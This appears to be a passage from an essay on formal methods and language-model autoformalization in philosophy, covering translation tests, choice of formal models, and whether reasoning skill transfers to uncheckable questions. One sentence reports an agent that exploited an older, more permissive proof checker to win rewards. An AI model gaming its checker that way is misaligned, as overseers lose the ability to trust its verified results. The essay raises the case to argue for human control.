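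Nakamura expresses this addition as the axiom that any two distinct substances differ in at least one attribute. Lean verifies a six-line proof that, given this axiom, substances with all the same attributes are identical. Proposition V does not follow from the axiom, and Lean verifies a counterexample with four elements. For example, a substance with thought and extension differs in an attribute from a substance with only thought, but they still share one.

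This supports Bennett against one precise version of the reply. Della Rocca can answer that the axiom is too weak to express his principle, and Nakamura doesn't test stronger versions. The formalization also depends on how one reads Spinoza's Latin, which principles one counts as his own, and extra axioms linking how things exist with how we conceive of them. The same method gave a similar result for part of the argument that God is the only substance. Deriving the missing axiom there requires assuming something equally strong.

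### Measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics

Neither project measured how accurately a language model translates philosophy, and no published benchmark seems to do so. Mensfelt and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on translation into formal languages and sorted them into mathematics, logical inference, planning and knowledge representation. The figures below come from mathematics unless stated otherwise.

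*MASA* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas 2025) describes a system in which agents built on a single language model draft, criticize and correct translations of competition problems into Lean. With GPT-4.1-mini, 61.89 per cent of the translations both passed Lean's checks and matched the original in meaning, compared with 35.25 per cent for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether the meanings matched, including for its own translations. In a separate test with Isabelle, error messages raised GPT-4.1-mini's share of grammatical translations from 76 to 86 per cent, but the corrected versions resembled the expert translations slightly less.

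Those models are small by current standards, and newer ones have taken on much larger formalizations. In *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs*, Kaliszyk (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with occasional human steering, turned 39 sections of a topology textbook into 78,277 lines of Isabelle in 19 working days. The output contains 693 proved statements, but Kaliszyk still lists "Does the autoformalization make sense?" among the open questions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) relays a report that Claude completed a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with about fourteen million lines of verified Lean.

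The closest figures for ordinary language come from logic exercises. In *Using Large Language Models for (De-)Formalization and Natural Argumentation Exercises*, Carl (2023) gave GPT-4-Turbo everyday sentences and a fixed vocabulary. It correctly translated 55 of 57 sentences into propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") and 46 of 50 into first-order logic. Most of the sentences were simple, and the task did not require finding hidden premises.

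Models sometimes mistranslate strange claims, which are common in philosophy. An older model turned "Barking dogs don't bark" into a formula about biting, as in the proverb "Barking dogs don't bite." GPT-4-Turbo's output described one self-contradictory sentence as impossible to express in logic. Errors like these could replace an author's unusual claim with a familiar one, or leave out the contradiction that a critic was looking for.

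Success in mathematics may not carry over to philosophy, because mathematicians mostly agree on what their terms mean. Even so, Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, a single statement, took 11 years and many definitions and lemmas. Once such definitions are in a library, a model can reuse them, but philosophy has no comparable library to settle what "foreknows" or "substance" means. Whether any formal concept captures the informal one is a further problem. A missing step in a mathematical proof can usually be proved, while a missing premise in a philosophical argument may be as doubtful as the conclusion.

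### Tests of faithful translation

People use several tests to find out whether a formula means what the original sentence meant.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type-checking: does the proof assistant accept the formula? | bad grammar, undefined terms | well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning |
| Consistency: can all the premises be true together? | premises from which anything follows | consistent premises that the author did not hold |
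| Back-translation into English | missing, added or swapped content | differences that English blurs |
| Agreement between independent translations | random slips, ambiguity in the original | errors that the translators share |
| Expert review | misreadings of the author | errors that experts overlook, and disputed readings |

Type-checking is automatic and takes little compute, but both readings of the foreknowledge premise pass it. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give a starker example, in which someone trying to formalize "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" instead writes "every prime number that equals 4 is odd". The statement type-checks, and Lean also accepts a proof of it because no prime number equals 4.

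A consistency test would catch that mistake, since nothing satisfies the conditions. It would also show that Gödel's original axioms are inconsistent. Anything follows from inconsistent axioms, so a proof assistant would have accepted a proof from them that God exists or a proof that he doesn't.

In back-translation, a second translator turns the formula into English without seeing the original, and someone compares the two sentences. This works well for catching a missing "not" or clause. But it can miss a difference in what "must" applies to, because "if God foreknows that I will act, I must act" is a natural English version of both "□(if K then A)" and "if K then □A". Similarly, "can choose to" can mean either that an act is permitted or that it is optional. A stilted translation, such as "in every possible world, if God foreknows that I act, then I act", is safer.

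When two people or models translate an argument independently, a prover can test whether their formulas are equivalent. If they chose different readings of the foreknowledge premise, the test fails and reveals the ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially between models trained on similar texts.

Equivalence is also hard to use as a test of translation. Carl notes that any two theorems are equivalent if one may assume enough mathematics, so "1 = 1" would be a good translation of Pythagoras' theorem. He therefore counts two formulas as equivalent only when logic alone proves it. This test still fails for logical truths, since they are all equivalent to one another. It can also be too strict. A translator who writes K as a single letter and one who splits it into "God foreknows" and "I act" may both have done well, but no prover can show that their formulas are equivalent until someone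 connects the two vocabularies.

Only expert review directly addresses what the author meant. Mensfelt and colleagues describe manual evaluation as reliable but costly and hard to scale. In philosophy its reliability is also limited because experts can disagree, as Bennett and Della Rocca do about what Spinoza was entitled to assume. One can ask a living author whether she meant the first or the second reading, but she may never have noticed the difference.

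### Whether a machine-made proof can justify a conclusion

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that proofs written by language models cannot give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They accept that such a proof might make a theorem extremely probable, but say that mathematicians require something else, and do not count a very reliable statistical test for prime numbers as a proof either.

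Tanswell and Berg's main argument adapts a puzzle from Wittgenstein and Kripke about an operation, "quus", that gives the same results as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number. Nobody could tell from a finite list of sums whether a model had learned addition or quus. The same is true of every other concept and rule of inference the model uses, so its past success does not guarantee that it will go on as we expect. One could raise this doubt about people too, but Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way, whereas models already make strange and arbitrary errors.

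They argue that human checking does not solve the problem. Mathematicians know where other mathematicians tend to make mistakes, but a model can make them anywhere, and in fluent, professional prose. People are also bad at watching for rare errors, so checking gets harder as models improve.

Tanswell and Berg argue that autoformalization still relies on a language model to translate the argument, even though a proof assistant can check the result without fatigue. An "invalid" verdict may mean that the model garbled a good proof, and a "valid" one may mean that it made the theorem trivial, added an extra axiom or assumed the conclusion. Someone then has to check the formal version, which may be no easier than checking the original.

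One reply starts from the computer scientist Talia Ringer's remark that a model's unreliability does not matter when it writes formal proofs of theorems "we have already stated", because the proof assistant checks them. If a model had learned a deviant rule of inference and used it in a proof, the proof assistant would reject the proof. People still need to read the axioms, definitions and conclusion, but they can leave checking the proof to the proof assistant.

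This division of labour suits philosophy particularly well because the part people need to read is often short. For Scott's version of Gödel's argument, it consists of five axioms, three definitions and a conclusion, which a philosopher would have to examine anyway to decide whether to believe them. An "invalid" verdict can be just as easy to inspect if it comes with a counterexample like the two-world one for the foreknowledge argument. The philosopher can ask whether the author would accept the situation in the counterexample as possible, and correct the translation if not.

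The reply is incomplete. People also have to control which checker is used. In one of Kaliszyk's experiments, several agents competed for rewards, and one found and exploited an older, more permissive checker. Tanswell and Berg could also insist that trusting software is not the same as following a proof oneself. That objection matters less in philosophy than in mathematics, because philosophical axioms usually remain in doubt however certain the proof is.

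## Choosing the formal model

A proof shows what follows from a model's assumptions, but not whether the model represents the question someone asked. A proof can rule out a model by showing that its assumptions contradict each other, but it cannot show which of several consistent models is the right one.

### Bertrand's chord

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows how much depends on the choice of formal model. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If someone randomly draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

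Let the circle have a radius of 1. Each side of the triangle is then at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, and a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes closer to the centre than that. The answer depends on how one draws the chord:

- *Random ends.* Pick two points on the circle, with every point equally likely. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point is on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
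- *Random distance.* Pick a radius, then a point on it, with every distance from the centre equally likely. Draw the chord that crosses the radius at right angles there. It is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- *Random midpoint.* Pick a point inside the circle, with equal areas equally likely, and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. It is longer than a side if the point is less than 1/2 from the centre. That region has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

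All three calculations are correct, and a proof assistant would accept each of them. An experiment would not settle the matter, because the experimenter would first have to decide how to draw the chords.

"At random" suggests treating all the possibilities alike, a rule known as the principle of indifference. This is easy with a die, which has six faces. But a circle has infinitely many chords, and spreading their endpoints evenly around the circle leaves their midpoints unevenly spread inside it.

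The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the question had an answer after all. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer shouldn't depend on them. Imagine someone throwing long straws from a distance onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. If we moved the circle a little or drew a smaller one, the proportion of long chords should stay the same. By Jaynes's calculation, only the random-distance method meets this condition, so the answer is 1/2.

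This is a good argument about straws, but someone who picks the two ends by spinning a pointer will correctly get 1/3. Jaynes's condition is a further assumption about what the question meant. The rival models of Sleeping Beauty also give different answers, although nobody has miscalculated.

### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave an influential account of how to make such choices. He called the method *explication*, the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, discuss the four requirements he set for the new concept in 1950:

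- Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old concept, though considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it helps to state many general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap's example was the concept of a fish, which in everyday language once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could state more general truths about the narrower group. They gave up some similarity to gain fruitfulness, which Carnap seems to have considered the most important requirement.

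One also has to clarify which use of the old concept one wants to replace. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it applies to sentences, and didn't mean it to cover "true friend". Bertrand's question goes wrong at this preliminary stage because it doesn't specify what the random chord is for.

Carnap applied the method to the idea of evidence supporting a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that he distinguished two exact concepts. Evidence may make a hypothesis *probable*, so that its probability is above some threshold, or it may make the hypothesis *more probable* than before. A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.10 supports the diagnosis in the second sense but not in the first. The usual solution to the raven paradox uses the second sense.

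Dutilh Novaes and Reck see a tension between similarity and fruitfulness, which they call the "paradox of adequate formalization". A formal concept has to be close enough to the informal one to be about the same thing, but we learn something new from it only if it differs. Carnap avoids the paradox by not requiring a perfect match.

They defend formal methods by comparing them with simple statistical formulas. One formula predicts the later prices of Bordeaux wines from summer temperature, rain at harvest time and rainfall the previous winter. Although it ignores most of what expert tasters consider, its predictions are more accurate than those based on the prices of the young wines, which largely reflect the tasters' opinions.

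The comparison supports the claim that a formal tool can improve on intuition by leaving things out. But we know the wine formula left out the right things only because we could compare its predictions with the prices the wines eventually sold for. We have no similar later result against which to check a theory of evidence or rational choice.

### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the typical philosophical problem. Suppose someone worries that God's foreknowledge leaves her without free will, and a philosopher defines a "free" act as one that nobody forced on the agent at gunpoint. The definition is reasonably exact and very simple, and it quickly follows that foreknowledge is compatible with freedom. But this doesn't address her worry, which wasn't about being forced at gunpoint.

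Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous. In a more precise language, the original problem may disappear and a clearer one may replace it. He thought nothing was lost when this happened, because the original problem came from the way people had worded it. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority, since people could grow up speaking very different languages.

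Carnap's reply is convincing when he can point to an ambiguity, as he could with "support". But it doesn't show that every philosophical problem rests on an ambiguity, and a philosopher who offers a new definition still has to explain which meanings the old question confused. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2020) argues that "changing the subject" is an unfair summary of Strawson's full critique, which is harder to answer.

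### Models that everyone knows to be false

Williamson compares formal philosophy with the parts of science that study complicated systems. Biologists use a pair of equations to explain why the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall. The equations ignore the rabbits' food supply and treat the number of rabbits as continuous, allowing values such as 199.5. They are false, but they still predict the general pattern.

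Many philosophers reject a theory as soon as someone finds a counterexample. Williamson calls this method "error-fragile", because one mistaken judgment about a case can eliminate a true theory for good. Comparing models on many points makes each judgment less decisive.

He illustrates the value of simple models with a lottery of 100,000 numbered tickets. Suppose you accept every statement that is at least 95 per cent probable. You then accept that the winning number is at least 5,001, and also that it is at most 95,000. But you don't accept that both are true, because the probability that the number is between 5,001 and 95,000 is only 90 per cent. Any threshold above 0 and below 100 per cent leads to the same problem in a lottery with enough tickets.

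In a real lottery, the organizers might have miscounted the tickets. Adding details like this to the model would make the calculation longer without removing the problem, so the problem is a real lesson about acceptance and probability. The half rabbit, by contrast, is an artefact, a by-product of simplification. Williamson says that telling lessons from artefacts takes skill, and that philosophers are still learning it.

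Philosophers often disagree about whether a result is an artefact of the model or a real feature of what it models. In standard deontic logic, "you ought to post the letter" entails "you ought to post the letter or burn it". Defenders treat this as a harmless by-product, while critics treat it as a sign that the logic is wrong. Williamson's method protects good models from hasty refutation, but it can also protect bad ones, because a defender can call any awkward result an artefact.

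### Fitting formulas to arguments

The literature on choosing formulas for particular sentences is more detailed. Michels reports that Georg Brun distinguishes correct formalizations from adequate ones. A formalization is *correct* if it captures the features of a sentence that matter to validity. On one account, these features are the sentence's truth conditions. On another, they are its inferential connections, so every formally valid argument that uses the formula must correspond to a good argument in English.

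An *adequate* formalization must get the truth conditions right and must also avoid making a connection between sentences trivial when it isn't. For example, a logician might want to prove that "Every prime number is odd or equal to 2" and "there is no prime number that is neither odd nor equal to 2" are equivalent. She could translate both sentences with one formula and get the truth conditions of both right, but the proof would then be trivial, because any formula is equivalent to itself.

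Mark Sainsbury proposed a stricter test, under which every logical symbol in the formula must match a single English expression that makes the same contribution to the sentence's truth conditions. Because "the ball is red" contains no "and", the test rules out translating it as "the ball is red and the ball is coloured" to make "the ball is coloured" follow by logic alone.

Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda judge formulas by their place in a whole network of inferences. In *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, Reinmuth argues that the criteria they state still apply to one formula at a time and do not rule out trivial equivalences like the one about primes. He looks for criteria that apply to several formulas together.

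Judgments about arguments can also change the model. "Donald embraced Orman at noon" clearly implies "Donald embraced Orman". If a logician represents the first sentence as a relation between two people and a time, and the second as a relation between two people, the inference isn't formally valid. Donald Davidson instead read the first sentence as "there was an embrace of Orman by Donald, and it happened at noon". On this reading, the inference is valid because it only drops the last part. But the new formula is true only if embraces exist, so a philosopher who believes only in people and objects has to find another translation or change her mind about events.

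This mutual adjustment is called *reflective equilibrium*. You start with your views on a subject and try to systematize them in a theory. When the two conflict, you adjust one or the other until they agree (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*). Brun's *Reconstructing Arguments* applies this method to the analysis of arguments, where extracting an argument from a text, formalizing it and testing its validity can each lead you to revise the other steps and the theory of valid inference.

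Reflective equilibrium describes well what careful philosophers do, but it doesn't guarantee that two of them will reach the same position. Someone who is very sure that only objects exist may reach a stable position without events, while Davidson's stable position includes them.

### Checks that narrow the choice

Philosophers can still rule out many models by testing them on cases that nobody disputes. For example, a simple logic of tense with operators for "it was the case that" and "it will be the case that" is too weak to express the sentence "one day all persons now alive will be dead". The closest it comes is "it will be the case that everyone who is alive is dead", which describes a future time when people are both alive and dead.

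There are at least two ways to repair the simple logic. We can add an operator for "now", which refers back to the present, or we can drop the tense operators and talk about times directly, as in "there is a later time at which everyone alive at the present time is dead". Both give the right reading. The second needs no special operators, but Arthur Prior preferred the first because he thought tense more fundamental than time. Agreement about the sentence is enough to rule out the simple logic, but not to settle the dispute between Prior and his opponents.

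An old example from Augustus De Morgan has the same result. "All horses are animals, so all heads of horses are heads of animals" is a good argument, and a translation must show that it is. Two translations of the conclusion do so:

- Whenever something is the head of a horse, that horse is an animal, and the thing is its head.
- Whenever something is the head of some horse, it is the head of some animal.

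The first translation implies the second, but not the other way round. If a horse that was not an animal shared its head with an animal, the second could be true and the first false. No one has firm opinions about such a case, and the argument is valid on both translations, so its validity can't show which is better.

A formal model can be worth using even if it fails this kind of test. Mathematicians still find the standard first-order axioms of arithmetic useful, although the axioms are true of some strange structures as well as the ordinary whole numbers and leave some arithmetical truths unprovable.

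A second check is to see whether a result holds in several rival models. Bertrand's three methods give different probabilities that a random chord is longer than the triangle's side, but all are at most 1/2. If we instead pick a point inside the circle, with equal areas equally likely, and draw a line through it in a random direction, the probability is about 0.61. How much agreement between models should reassure us depends on the range of models tried, and models from a single tradition may share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

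Theorems can help by showing which assumptions produce a conclusion. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that some plausible assumptions about support lead to the absurd result that every statement supports every other. A short version of the argument needs two assumptions:

1. Evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it.
2. Evidence that supports a hypothesis also supports whatever the hypothesis entails.

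Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. E is the statement "the first coin landed heads", and F is "the second coin landed heads". "E and F" entails E, so by the first assumption E supports "E and F". "E and F" also entails F, so by the second assumption E supports F. Together, the assumptions make one coin's result evidence about the other's, and the same steps work for almost any two statements.

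Carnap distinguished two concepts of support, and each assumption sounded right because readers applied a different one to it. If "supports" means "makes more probable", the first assumption holds here, since E raises the probability of "E and F" from 1/4 to 1/2, but the second fails, because the probability of F stays at 1/2. If "supports" means "makes highly probable", the second assumption holds, because whatever a hypothesis entails is at least as probable as the hypothesis, but the first fails, since 1/2 is not a high probability.

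This is about as much as proof can contribute to the choice of model. It showed that nobody can keep both assumptions, and probability theory then showed which assumption goes with which concept. Neither can settle which concept a scientist means when she says that a result "supports" her theory, because that depends on the scientist.

### The regress

We need criteria to choose between the models that survive, and we can disagree about those too. Suppose two philosophers agree that model A deserves 9 out of 10 for similarity and 4 for fruitfulness, while model B deserves 5 and 7. If both criteria count equally, A scores higher, 13 to 12. If fruitfulness counts double, B scores higher, 19 to 17. Anyone who wants to count it double needs a reason, and that reason will rely on a further standard that someone else can question.

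Carnap's view allows for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not think that a concept has a single correct explication, and the question of which is better has to be asked in a language outside all the candidates. For him, the answer depends on what we want the concept for. This stops the regress when people share a purpose, but not when they disagree about what a theory is for, as some parties to the dispute over Newcomb's problem seem to.

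Defenders of reflective equilibrium can treat criteria as further commitments, open to adjustment like the rest. Critics object that the method is too vague to guide anyone. In reply, Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* presents a formal model of the method, whose components include an agent's commitments and a theory meant to systematize them. The model is evidence that the idea can be spelled out consistently, but whether it represents what philosophers mean by reflective equilibrium is again a question about choosing a formal model.

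The regress doesn't make every choice arbitrary, because two people can compare models by standards they both accept, even if neither could prove that the standards are right. Scientists choose models this way too. They are better off mainly because a bad forecast counts against a model by almost anyone's standards, while philosophers seldom have forecasts to test.

### What a test of language models would need

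QMFOL, ZebraLogic and ProofGrid fix the logic in advance, so good scores on them are not direct evidence that a language model can choose a formal model well. Most of DTBench's capability questions also seem to be about what given decision theories imply. A test of this skill would have to present several formal models of an informal question, all free of mathematical errors, and require the language model to select, criticize or compare them.

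Some of these tasks could have checkable answers. Bertrand's problem has a definite answer once the question describes how someone draws the chord:

| How the chord comes about | Probability that it is longer than the side |
|---|---|
| Someone spins a pointer twice to mark the two ends | 1/3 |
| Someone throws long straws from a distance onto a floor with a circle on it, and one of them crosses the circle | 1/2 |
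| A dart hits the disc at a random point, which becomes the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |
| A dart hits the disc at a random point, and someone draws a line through it in a random direction | about 0.61 |
| Someone draws a chord "at random" | no single answer |

A good reasoner would choose the right model in the first four cases and explain what information is missing in the last. The problem is famous, so the test would need to disguise it, perhaps as a story about laser beams crossing a round room. It would also need many other problems, since an AI could memorize this one family.

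For most philosophical questions nobody can supply the missing information, so the test would have to rely on expert judgment. The 2025 dataset of rated arguments by Cooper and colleagues suggests a way to do this. They think it is easier to judge an argument within a debate than to judge who is right, so their experts rated 951 critiques of short texts. The experts assessed, among other things, how central the criticized point was to the text, how successful the attack was and whether the critique's claims were true. Researchers can compare a language model's ratings with the experts'.

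In a test of model choice, the critiques would be objections to formal models. One might be that the lottery model assumes a known number of tickets, and another that the simple tense logic cannot refer back to the present. Both objections are true, but the first hardly matters, while the second is serious enough to rule out the model. A language model that rated them alike would lack the skill Williamson describes.

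Such a test would also have to hide irrelevant clues. In the existing dataset, the experts' own long critiques are almost always strong, while language models' critiques are disproportionately weak, so a judge could score well by recognizing the style. The experts should come from rival camps, because a critic and a defender of standard deontic logic may rate the same objection very differently. Cooper and colleagues had experts discuss their largest disagreements and add revised ratings, but kept the original ones. If the experts still disagreed after discussion, a language model could raise its score on those items only by imitating one side.

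## Arguments that checkable skill does or does not carry over

Expert ratings of arguments are slow and expensive to collect, while a program can mark any number of proofs, so developers have good reason to keep training models mainly on questions with checkable answers. Does that training also make them better at questions without such answers?

### Knowledge that evolution did not select for

One argument that it does compares AI training with evolution. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues roughly as follows:

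1. Humans know the answers to some philosophical questions.
2. Evolution did not select them for this. It selected for reproduction, and a general ability to reason was a means to that.
3. So a process that selects for something else can produce philosophical knowledge.
4. AI training also selects for reasoning, and developers can aim at philosophical skill more directly than evolution did.
5. So AI training can probably produce philosophical knowledge too.

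Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that 1/3 is the right answer in Sleeping Beauty, which halfers would dispute. But the first premise needs only some examples, and others are less controversial. For example, we know that the universe is billions of years old, although no observation could rule out that it began five minutes ago with every appearance of age. A critic might say that people get philosophical questions right only when the answers depend on human attitudes, as the answers to moral questions might. Bentham's Bulldog replies that whether God exists does not depend on our attitudes.

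The step to the conclusion is weaker. Evolution is a single case, so it shows that selection for other things *can* produce philosophical knowledge, not that it usually does. Our ancestors also faced a wide variety of problems, while training on mathematics and code is much narrower. On the other hand, a language model first learns from huge amounts of human writing, including philosophy, so it doesn't have to discover everything itself. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and is unsure whether general superintelligence would be enough.

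### Skills that philosophy shares with other subjects

A second argument is that training on checkable questions should make a reasoner better at philosophy. Much of philosophers' work consists of finding errors, drawing distinctions and thinking of counterexamples. Mathematics, science and programming require the same skills, and training on checkable questions improves them.

Logic students learn that "everyone loves someone" can mean either that each person loves someone or other, or that there is one person everyone loves. A student who has learned this will more easily notice that "necessarily" can apply to different parts of a sentence about God's foreknowledge.

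In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman gave the example of opponents of women's rights, who used to argue that it would be bad to let women into a profession because women did not want to enter it. You can see the mistake without a moral theory, because if women did not want to enter, there would have been no point in keeping them out.

This argument is convincing about criticizing arguments but less so about reaching verdicts. Someone who finds the ambiguity in the foreknowledge argument still has to decide whether God's past knowledge leaves us free. Even after the bad arguments on a question are ruled out, good ones often remain on both sides, and someone has to weigh them.

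### Shulman's proposal

Shulman also proposed studying reasoning experimentally. Researchers would write reasoning rules in ordinary language, such as "ask whether you would accept this argument if the political parties were reversed". AI systems would apply the rules, and researchers would measure how each rule affected accuracy on questions with knowable answers. They would then pick a small set of rules that worked well and apply them to harder topics, including philosophy.

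Some rules already have a track record. According to Shulman, only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, meaning that other researchers get the same result when they repeat them. When a journal commits to publishing a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, the findings replicate about as often as they should.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a bolder version, the "Carl plan". Developers build several superintelligent AIs that reason differently, for instance in how much weight they give to intuitions or to simplicity. They find out which AI does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers to philosophical questions. The argument behind the plan is short:

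1. A certain way of reasoning does better than its rivals on checkable questions.
2. The way of reasoning that does best on checkable questions also does best on the others.
3. So this way of reasoning does best on the others.

Experiments can establish the first premise but cannot directly establish the second, because nobody can mark the answers to uncheckable questions. Shulman made the more cautious claim that extending well-tested rules to hard topics would probably be much better than our current reasoning about them. That could be true even if the answers were often wrong.

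### Why philosophy might be different

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, doubts that philosophy will keep pace with science. He argues that we understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does. Mathematicians have axiomatic set theory, and there is an idealized formula for learning from data, Solomonoff induction, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start. Philosophers have nothing comparable. The methods people use in the two fields also look different on the surface. He concludes that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both.

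In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares AI philosophy to AI-generated hands, which at the time often had four or six fingers. Developers could expect to fix the hands eventually because anyone can recognize a bad one, the anatomy is well understood, and photographers can take more pictures of hands. Good philosophy, by contrast, is scarce in the training data, and nobody can quickly produce more of it. We also lack explicit principles to build in and an easy way to tell whether a model is improving.

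Williamson, who defends model-building in philosophy, thinks philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. People can do philosophy without an explicit theory of how it works, so an AI model might learn to do it without one too. But without such a theory, it is hard to tell whether the AI model has learned. Dai worries that AI models might seem to improve at philosophy without actually improving, and that people would then start to trust them.

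Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more consistent. Someone who starts with false moral beliefs could then end up with moral beliefs that are more consistent but still false. An experiment would eventually contradict false beliefs in physics, but an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree about ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog hopes that superintelligent AIs would also have better starting points, because they wouldn't share human biases such as neglecting the scale of problems too big to visualize. That would help with factual mistakes. But whether 1,000 deaths are a thousand times as bad as one is a moral question, and anyone who calls the ordinary human reaction a bias has already answered part of it.

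Success on checkable questions might even reinforce habits that do harm elsewhere. A programmer can write ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes the tests. If she does the same with a question that has no test, she may keep only the most persuasive of ten guesses. Training problems also nearly always have an answer, so always giving one works well in training. A reasoner with this habit will name a probability when asked about a chord drawn "at random", when she should ask how the chord is chosen.

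Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) gives reasons to expect different methods to suit different fields. People who build technology usually get better feedback and can more easily use precise mathematical models. Forecasting, strategy and philosophy tend to depend more on combining messy information from many subjects, and political bias is often a bigger problem there.

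Philosophy may also depend on people in a way that mathematics does not. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes much of philosophy as extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, an AI might know that a person will agree to a plan if asked one way and refuse if asked another. It then has to decide which wordings would be manipulative, and asking the person won't help. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become able to do such philosophy well, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

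But Carlsmith also thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, especially in ethics, only ways that people would endorse on reflection. Two equally good mathematicians could then extend the concept "manipulative" differently, and learning more mathematics would not resolve their disagreement. He suggests that teaching an AI this sort of philosophy may be more like introducing it to a culture than teaching it science.

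Bentham's Bulldog uses a similar idea to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. If moral truths are facts about what we would value under certain conditions, they are checkable, which should make them easier for AIs to find. They may be checkable in principle, but nobody can put people in ideal conditions for reflection and record the results, and philosophers disagree about which conditions would be ideal.

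### Two methods with the same record

Suppose that R and S are two ways of reasoning that give the same answer to every checkable question. But R leads to the conclusion that free will is compatible with determinism, and S to the conclusion that it isn't.

Now suppose that all their checkable answers turn out to be right. Call this evidence E. If R is right about everything, E was certain, and if S is right about everything, E was just as certain. By Bayes' theorem,

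P(R is right | E) / P(S is right | E) = P(R is right) / P(S is right)

so the evidence leaves the ratio between the two where it was. Say that someone starts with a credence of 0.3 that R is right about everything, 0.1 that S is, and 0.6 that only some other method is. If E rules out all the other methods, her credences rise to 0.75 and 0.25. R now looks much better than it did, but it is still exactly three times as credible as S. A million more correct answers would not change that.

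Any reason to prefer R must therefore come from somewhere else, possibly from its simplicity. S might be the rule "reason like R, except about free will", and we would have little reason to adopt it. This is why Shulman wants a small, simple set of rules. A big enough rulebook could contain a separate answer to every question, so its writers could put in whatever philosophical answers they liked.

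Simplicity does not exclude every rival, though. Perhaps R favours general principles when they conflict with intuitions about particular cases, while S favours the intuitions, and neither is obviously simpler. R and S might reach the same answers in science, where experiments can correct both principles and intuitions, but they could reach different answers in ethics.

The preference for simplicity needs a defence too. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that good performance offers very little guidance about what it is rational to believe or do. They think we also need principles that do not rest on performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler theories. Defending simplicity by citing the success of simple theories in science would be circular, because it relies on the inference from checkable to uncheckable questions that we were trying to justify.

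The dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes a more general point with a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme's spokesperson says that it has always paid people back, so the prediction that it will pay the next investors is purely empirical. Another character replies that no one can get from past observations to a prediction without some theory to connect them. The spokesperson's theory, that the scheme will go on as before, is false.

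Shulman's proposal also needs a theory of this kind. The most plausible one is that success on checkable questions and success on philosophical ones have the same causes. If people go wrong about free will for the same reasons they go wrong in forecasting, such as wishful thinking or overlooking an assumption, then a method that prevents these mistakes in forecasting should also help with free will. This is believable for mistakes in reasoning but less so for mistaken moral intuitions, which may have no counterpart among checkable questions.

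### Looking for evidence near the border

Some questions can't be checked when a reasoner answers them but can be checked later. Shulman suggests using these to validate methods, for instance by asking whether an AI that knew only the data available in 1900 could have foreseen quantum mechanics. Forethought similarly suggests that forecasts of events up to a year ahead could be used to test methods for longer-range forecasts, whose results come too late to train on.

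People would have to be able to understand the lessons. We can examine a lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to work well" and ask whether the reasons for it still apply ten years ahead, or in ethics. If all we know is that a certain 100,000-word prompt gives good results, we can't judge where it will stop working.

Shulman points out that there are few such tests because large historical developments are connected. An AI that has learned the right answer about quantum mechanics also has a hint about nuclear weapons. The questions that become checkable may also be unusual. Philosophical questions tend to move into other subjects once people find a reliable method for answering them, as happened with much of physics, so the questions still in philosophy are those without such a method.

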